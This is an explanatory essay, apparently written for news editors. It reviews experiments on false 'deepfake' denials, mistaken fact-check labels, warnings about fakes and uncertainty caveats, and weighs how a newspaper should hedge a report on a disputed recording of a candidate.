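Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that false denials could work against video too. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the rest read an invented apology.

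The politicians who called the video a deepfake scored 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale of leadership ability than those who apologised. This difference is roughly one standard deviation, about five times a typical gain for text in the American experiments.

However, Schiff and colleagues compared a denial of a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk at work. The 1.22 points therefore combine any gain from the denial with any loss from the apology. The average rating was about 4.2 after a denial and 3.0 after an apology. If politicians who said nothing would have scored 4.0, the lie gained them only 0.2 points, but if they would have scored 3.0, it accounts for the whole difference. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw no response, so their results can't separate the two effects.

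Most of the gain in the politician's leadership rating also didn't depend on people believing the video was fake. The denial raised that belief by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of belief was associated with a rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 points, or a sixth of the total gain. Even that share is uncertain, because the researchers could randomly assign the statements people received but not what they believed. People who had warmed to the politician for another reason may have been more willing to call the video fake.

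Using an apology as the comparison probably isn't the whole explanation, since denials beat apologies by only 0.10 standard deviations in the American text experiment. The scandals may matter too. Someone who apologises for an offensive remark admits to words the audience has already read, but someone who apologises for being drunk confirms that drink caused the slurring. Grohmann and colleagues also point out that half of the American team's videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to dismiss. The Germans mostly knew neither the politicians nor the clips, and by 2024 they had heard much more about deepfakes.

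The German result is a good reason not to assume that video evidence will defeat a false denial, but it is weak evidence of how much a liar gains. Its sample of 182 was too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.42 standard deviations. Neither team tested audio alone, which Schiff and colleagues list as an open question, so an editor can't use either result to estimate the effect of the candidate's denial.

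In July 2023, a recording circulated of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men discussing the 2018 revolution. Ardol posted that AI had generated it, but investigations found it authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), the public trusted his post less, and was more uncertain about it, than a post involving an actual deepfake. The researchers infer that the false denial deceived fewer people than the deepfake did. But different people made the two posts, and the public gave many reasons besides authenticity for distrusting them, so Ardol's reputation may explain some of the difference.

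Chesney and Citron feared that false denials would also reduce trust in the press. Experiments so far give little support for this. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on general trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found none when they compared denials with silence, though trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial than after an apology, possibly because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right. Each participant saw a single denial, so the results can't show how years of denials would affect trust.

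### A genuine speech with a false label

A politician has an obvious motive to deny a recording, so a verdict from what looks like a fact-checker may carry more weight. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested what happens when such a verdict is wrong. In the study, 788 Dutch adults watched a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a European commissioner, speaking about the European Union's Green Deal. Some participants then read an invented fact-check. A mild version said the video contained inaccurate claims and added, "We can't verify the empirical basis of these claims". A severe version called the video a deepfake made to deceive the public.

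Both versions made the genuine video less credible, and the mild one lowered its credibility as much as the severe one, even though people found the deepfake accusation itself less believable. The effect was still there three days later. A fact-check that arrived three days after the video also lowered its credibility, although ratings also fell a little among people who saw no fact-check. Neither version changed support for the Green Deal.

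The first-day results need some caution because three groups had seen only the video at that point, yet the ratings from two of them differed significantly from each other. The severe label had a clear effect when compared with two of those three groups. A pretest with 108 people gives a rough idea of the effect's size. The video scored 4.37 on a seven-point scale when shown alone, 3.84 with the mild label and 3.78 with the severe one.

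On the first day, the labels reduced confidence in the video more among people who thought climate change was urgent than among those who cared little about it, the opposite of what Hameleers and Marquart had expected. The more concerned group may have been keener to get the facts right, and so more willing to accept a correction. If so, a mistaken fact-check of the candidate's audio could do the most harm among the readers who follow the story most carefully.

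### Warnings that fakes exist

The vaguest hedge, a general reminder that AI can fake recordings, has been tested most directly. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said.

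The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect "a woman's right to choose", an unusual position for a Republican. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so they had some reason to be surprised.

The warnings made people more likely to call the videos fake whether they were real or not, and didn't help them tell the difference. Among people who watched the deepfake, the share who called it one rose from 24% to 35% because they had become more suspicious of videos in general.

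Whether such a warning helps depends on how many fakes people see. Suppose it makes viewers 11 percentage points more likely to call a clip fake, whether the clip is real or fake. If people watch 1,000 clips and 100 are fake, the warning produces 11 more correct rejections and 99 more wrong ones. It would increase the number of correct judgements only if more than half of the clips were fake. With one clip in ten fake, an editor might still choose to use the warning if believing a fake does at least nine times as much harm as doubting a real clip.

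The warning in these experiments appeared directly above the video, under the word "WARNING", so viewers could reasonably have taken it as a comment on that clip. The content of the message may also matter. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes an experiment in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Teaching people about fakes may be more useful than alarming them, although lessons about visible flaws go out of date.

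A newspaper may gain trust from general warnings about misinformation. *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* reports two experiments in which coverage of misinformation made people less trusting of news on social media but more trusting of print news. It apparently did so by making them value traditional journalistic standards more. The lower trust in social media could hurt a witness who posts a genuine video there.

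### What uncertainty does to trust

Leaving people unsure about a recording could in theory reduce their trust in other news. People often cite a British experiment with 2,005 participants as evidence. Participants watched one of three cuts of a synthetic video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. The full video revealed that a comedian was supplying the voice, and the two short cuts left this out. About 35% and 37% of those who saw the short cuts were unsure whether Obama had ever said it, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. Between 15% and 17% of each group believed he had said it.

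People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. But the unexplained cuts lowered trust through uncertainty by only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The researchers also didn't assign uncertainty at random, so something else about the unsure participants may explain their lower trust. The finding that explanation reduces uncertainty is better supported, and more useful to a newsroom that can offer an explanation.

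In a hedged report, unlike in those short cuts, the journalist tells readers about the doubt. The closest evidence comes from experiments on statistics. In the first, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some read only the estimate. Others also read a range, such as a minimum and maximum number of unemployed people, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

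The sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range had no significant effect on trust, although readers did notice the uncertainty. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, but not when the researchers repeated the test. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found the same pattern in two more studies. Vague wording lowered trust in the information in both studies, but trust in its source in only one.

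In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also varied the amount of doubt, telling some people that the number could be "slightly" higher or lower and others that it could be "a lot" higher or lower. This made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, and only a small difference to how much they trusted it. Readers seemed to notice the caveat more than its severity, much as the Dutch participants reacted similarly to a mild label and a severe one.

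These findings don't support printing detector scores, because the ranges described quantities that statisticians had measured. The closest equivalent for a recording might be a sentence that specifies what remains in doubt, such as "We have confirmed the street but not the date". That seems a sensible use of the result, but the ranges were about tigers and unemployment, so applying it to recordings is an extrapolation.

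### Disputes that reporters leave open

Raymond Pingree, then at Ohio State University, tested the effects of news reports that give both sides of a dispute without judging between them. In his study, 538 students each read one of four versions of an invented story about a health care bill. Ohio State News' *Passive news reports may lead readers to feel they can't find the truth* describes his main concern, that readers who keep seeing disputes reporters could have settled may conclude that they can't work out what is true in politics.

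In a later experiment, *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (Pingree, Brossard and McLeod, 2014) compared stories that left factual disputes open with stories in which the journalist said what the facts showed. The second kind corrected readers' beliefs, and readers thought it was better journalism and were more likely to want the same news source again. But it made readers who weren't interested in the issue less confident that they could find the truth about politics. The American Press Institute, which summarised the research for newsrooms, reports that these readers found politics more complicated after reading the story that settled the dispute.

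Pingree's disputes were about matters a reporter could look up, such as what a bill contained. His results are therefore a strong argument against printing only a politician's denial when hundreds of people watched him give the speech. They are less useful for the candidate's audio, where the reporter has looked and still doesn't know. The reporter can settle parts of that dispute, such as by reporting that the candidate offered no evidence for her claim, but Pingree's results don't show whether a partial answer has the same benefits.

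### Labels on some pictures and not others

A newsroom or platform that marks doubtful items also unintentionally sends a message about the items it leaves unmarked. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half of the pictures were AI-generated, and the claims were true for half of the AI pictures and half of the others. One group saw no labels, and a second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture. For a third group, one in three labels was wrong.

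The labels made participants slightly better at rejecting false claims shown with AI pictures. They rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But labels made people less willing to believe true claims shown with AI pictures, and more willing to believe false claims shown with ordinary photographs. Participants appeared to treat the label as a judgment of the claim, although it only described how the picture was made. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

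People kept relying on the labels when some were wrong. Wrongly labelling genuine photographs is the mistake that would most help someone denying real evidence. The researchers found no statistically significant effect from it, though the result was in the expected direction. Each participant saw only four such photographs, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

The effect on unlabelled pictures may be more worrying for a newsroom. Misleading war footage is often old and genuine, like the Dubai airport video that people passed off as Riyadh. Readers who get used to seeing caveats on suspect clips may assume that someone has checked both the picture and the caption when a clip has none.

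### Whether fact-checks undo the damage

The choice between hedging and waiting depends partly on how well a later correction works. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to an innocent politician, whether the videos were made with AI or simpler editing. Text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

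*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments that Hameleers and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch saw one of the moderate politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Most viewers doubted the videos but still thought less of the politicians. Fact-checks increased their doubts but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The politicians' own supporters reacted most negatively.

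The fact-checks may explain part of the disagreement. According to Petrova, the fact-checks in the Pelosi and Buma experiments refuted the statements in the videos point by point. A reader who learns that Buma's claims about immigrants are wrong could still blame him for making them. Telling readers that he never made the claims would have helped him more than telling them the claims were untrue. The outcomes and politicians also differed, so this is only a possible explanation, but newsrooms could easily act on it.

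Most of the damage to Pelosi and Buma had faded by the end of the week, which could be too late for a candidate who faces a vote in two days.

Fact-checks can work against false denials as well. In one of their experiments with text, Schiff and colleagues followed some denials with a statement rejecting the politician's claim, and the politician's gain disappeared. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant. Participants also read the fact-check right after the denial, whereas a newsroom that needs three days to authenticate a recording gives the audience's impression time to settle.

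### The case for hedging and the case against it

An editor who hedges avoids lending her newspaper's authority to a forgery and gives readers some warning that the recording may be fake. A correction may come late or fail to repair a reputation, so it is better if readers never believe the forgery. The experiments on statistics suggest that hedging wouldn't greatly reduce trust in the newspaper, because vague caveats hurt trust in the information more consistently than trust in the source.

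The weak point in this argument is that disbelief may not protect the person in the recording. Viewers doubted the Pelosi and Buma videos but still rated the politicians lower. If audio has the same effect, playing the forty-second clip with the label "unverified" could hurt an innocent candidate nearly as much as playing it without a caveat. It would be safer for her if the newspaper described the clip without playing it, since Dan found that text-only fakes did no substantial damage.

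But describing a genuine recording in words makes it easier to deny. In the American experiments, false denials worked against text and mostly failed against video. Publishing a recording makes a false denial harder to sustain if the recording is real, but does more damage if it is fake. This trade-off supports further checking more than it supports a fixed rule, and it suggests that newsrooms should let people hear or see recordings they have authenticated.

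The main argument against hedging is that it helps the person who is lying. Readers expect a politician to deny a scandal, but a newspaper that says "we could not verify this" has no obvious reason to protect her. The Dutch experiment shows that even mild doubt from an apparently neutral source can reduce belief in a genuine video for days. If readers notice doubt more than they notice how strong it is, a routine caveat from a newspaper that is almost certain a recording is real may reduce belief in it nearly as much as a caveat from one that has no idea.

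This is more serious if the newspaper's doubt adds to the effect of the denial. It might, because two sources now seem to agree, or it might add very little, because readers inclined to doubt the recording already do. None of these experiments combined a politician's denial with a newsroom's hedge, so they don't show which is right. The argument also applies mainly to vague hedges. A newspaper that writes "she claims it is fake but has offered no evidence, and one analyst found no sign of AI" expresses doubt about the denial as well as the recording.

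The experiments match the four kinds of hedge unevenly:

| Kind of hedge | Nearest experiments | What happened | Main difference from a disputed recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning about fakes | Ternovski and colleagues | People doubted real and fake videos more | Fairly close, though the warning didn't come from a news report |
| "Could not be independently verified" | van der Bles and colleagues; Hameleers and Marquart | Vague doubt lowered trust in a number; a false label lowered a video's credibility | One tested statistics, and the other's label also alleged errors |
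| Repeating a denial without judging it | Schiff and colleagues; Ohio State News | Denials helped after text and mostly not after video; open disputes may make readers feel they can't find the truth | No newspaper had tried to check the recording |
| Stating what reporters checked and found | Pingree, Brossard and McLeod | Readers had more accurate beliefs and thought the journalism was better | The reporters could settle the facts |

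The second and fourth rows have the largest gaps. The Dutch label included the words "We can't verify", but they referred to the claims in the speech, and the label also described some of those claims as wrong, so nobody can separate the effect of the hedge from the effect of the accusation. The journalists in Pingree's experiment reached an answer, but the careful version of the candidate's story, "Analysts can't yet say whether leaked recording of candidate is real", gives none. None of these experiments tested a report of an inconclusive result.

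A direct test would give people a disputed recording, the politician's denial and a newspaper report. Half would hear a genuine recording and half a synthetic one. Within each half, only the newspaper's wording would vary, with one group for each of the four kinds of hedge and a fifth with no hedge. The researchers would ask whether people believed the recording, what they thought of the politician and whether they trusted the newspaper. A few days later, they would reveal whether the recording was genuine and ask again, to see whether readers of a careful hedge accept the answer more easily than readers of a vague one.

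The experiment would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,570 people in each. Ten groups would require about 15,700 people, slightly more than Schiff and colleagues recruited for all five of their experiments. With 390 people in each group, researchers could detect a difference of 0.20, which is about the gain a false denial produced after a text report.
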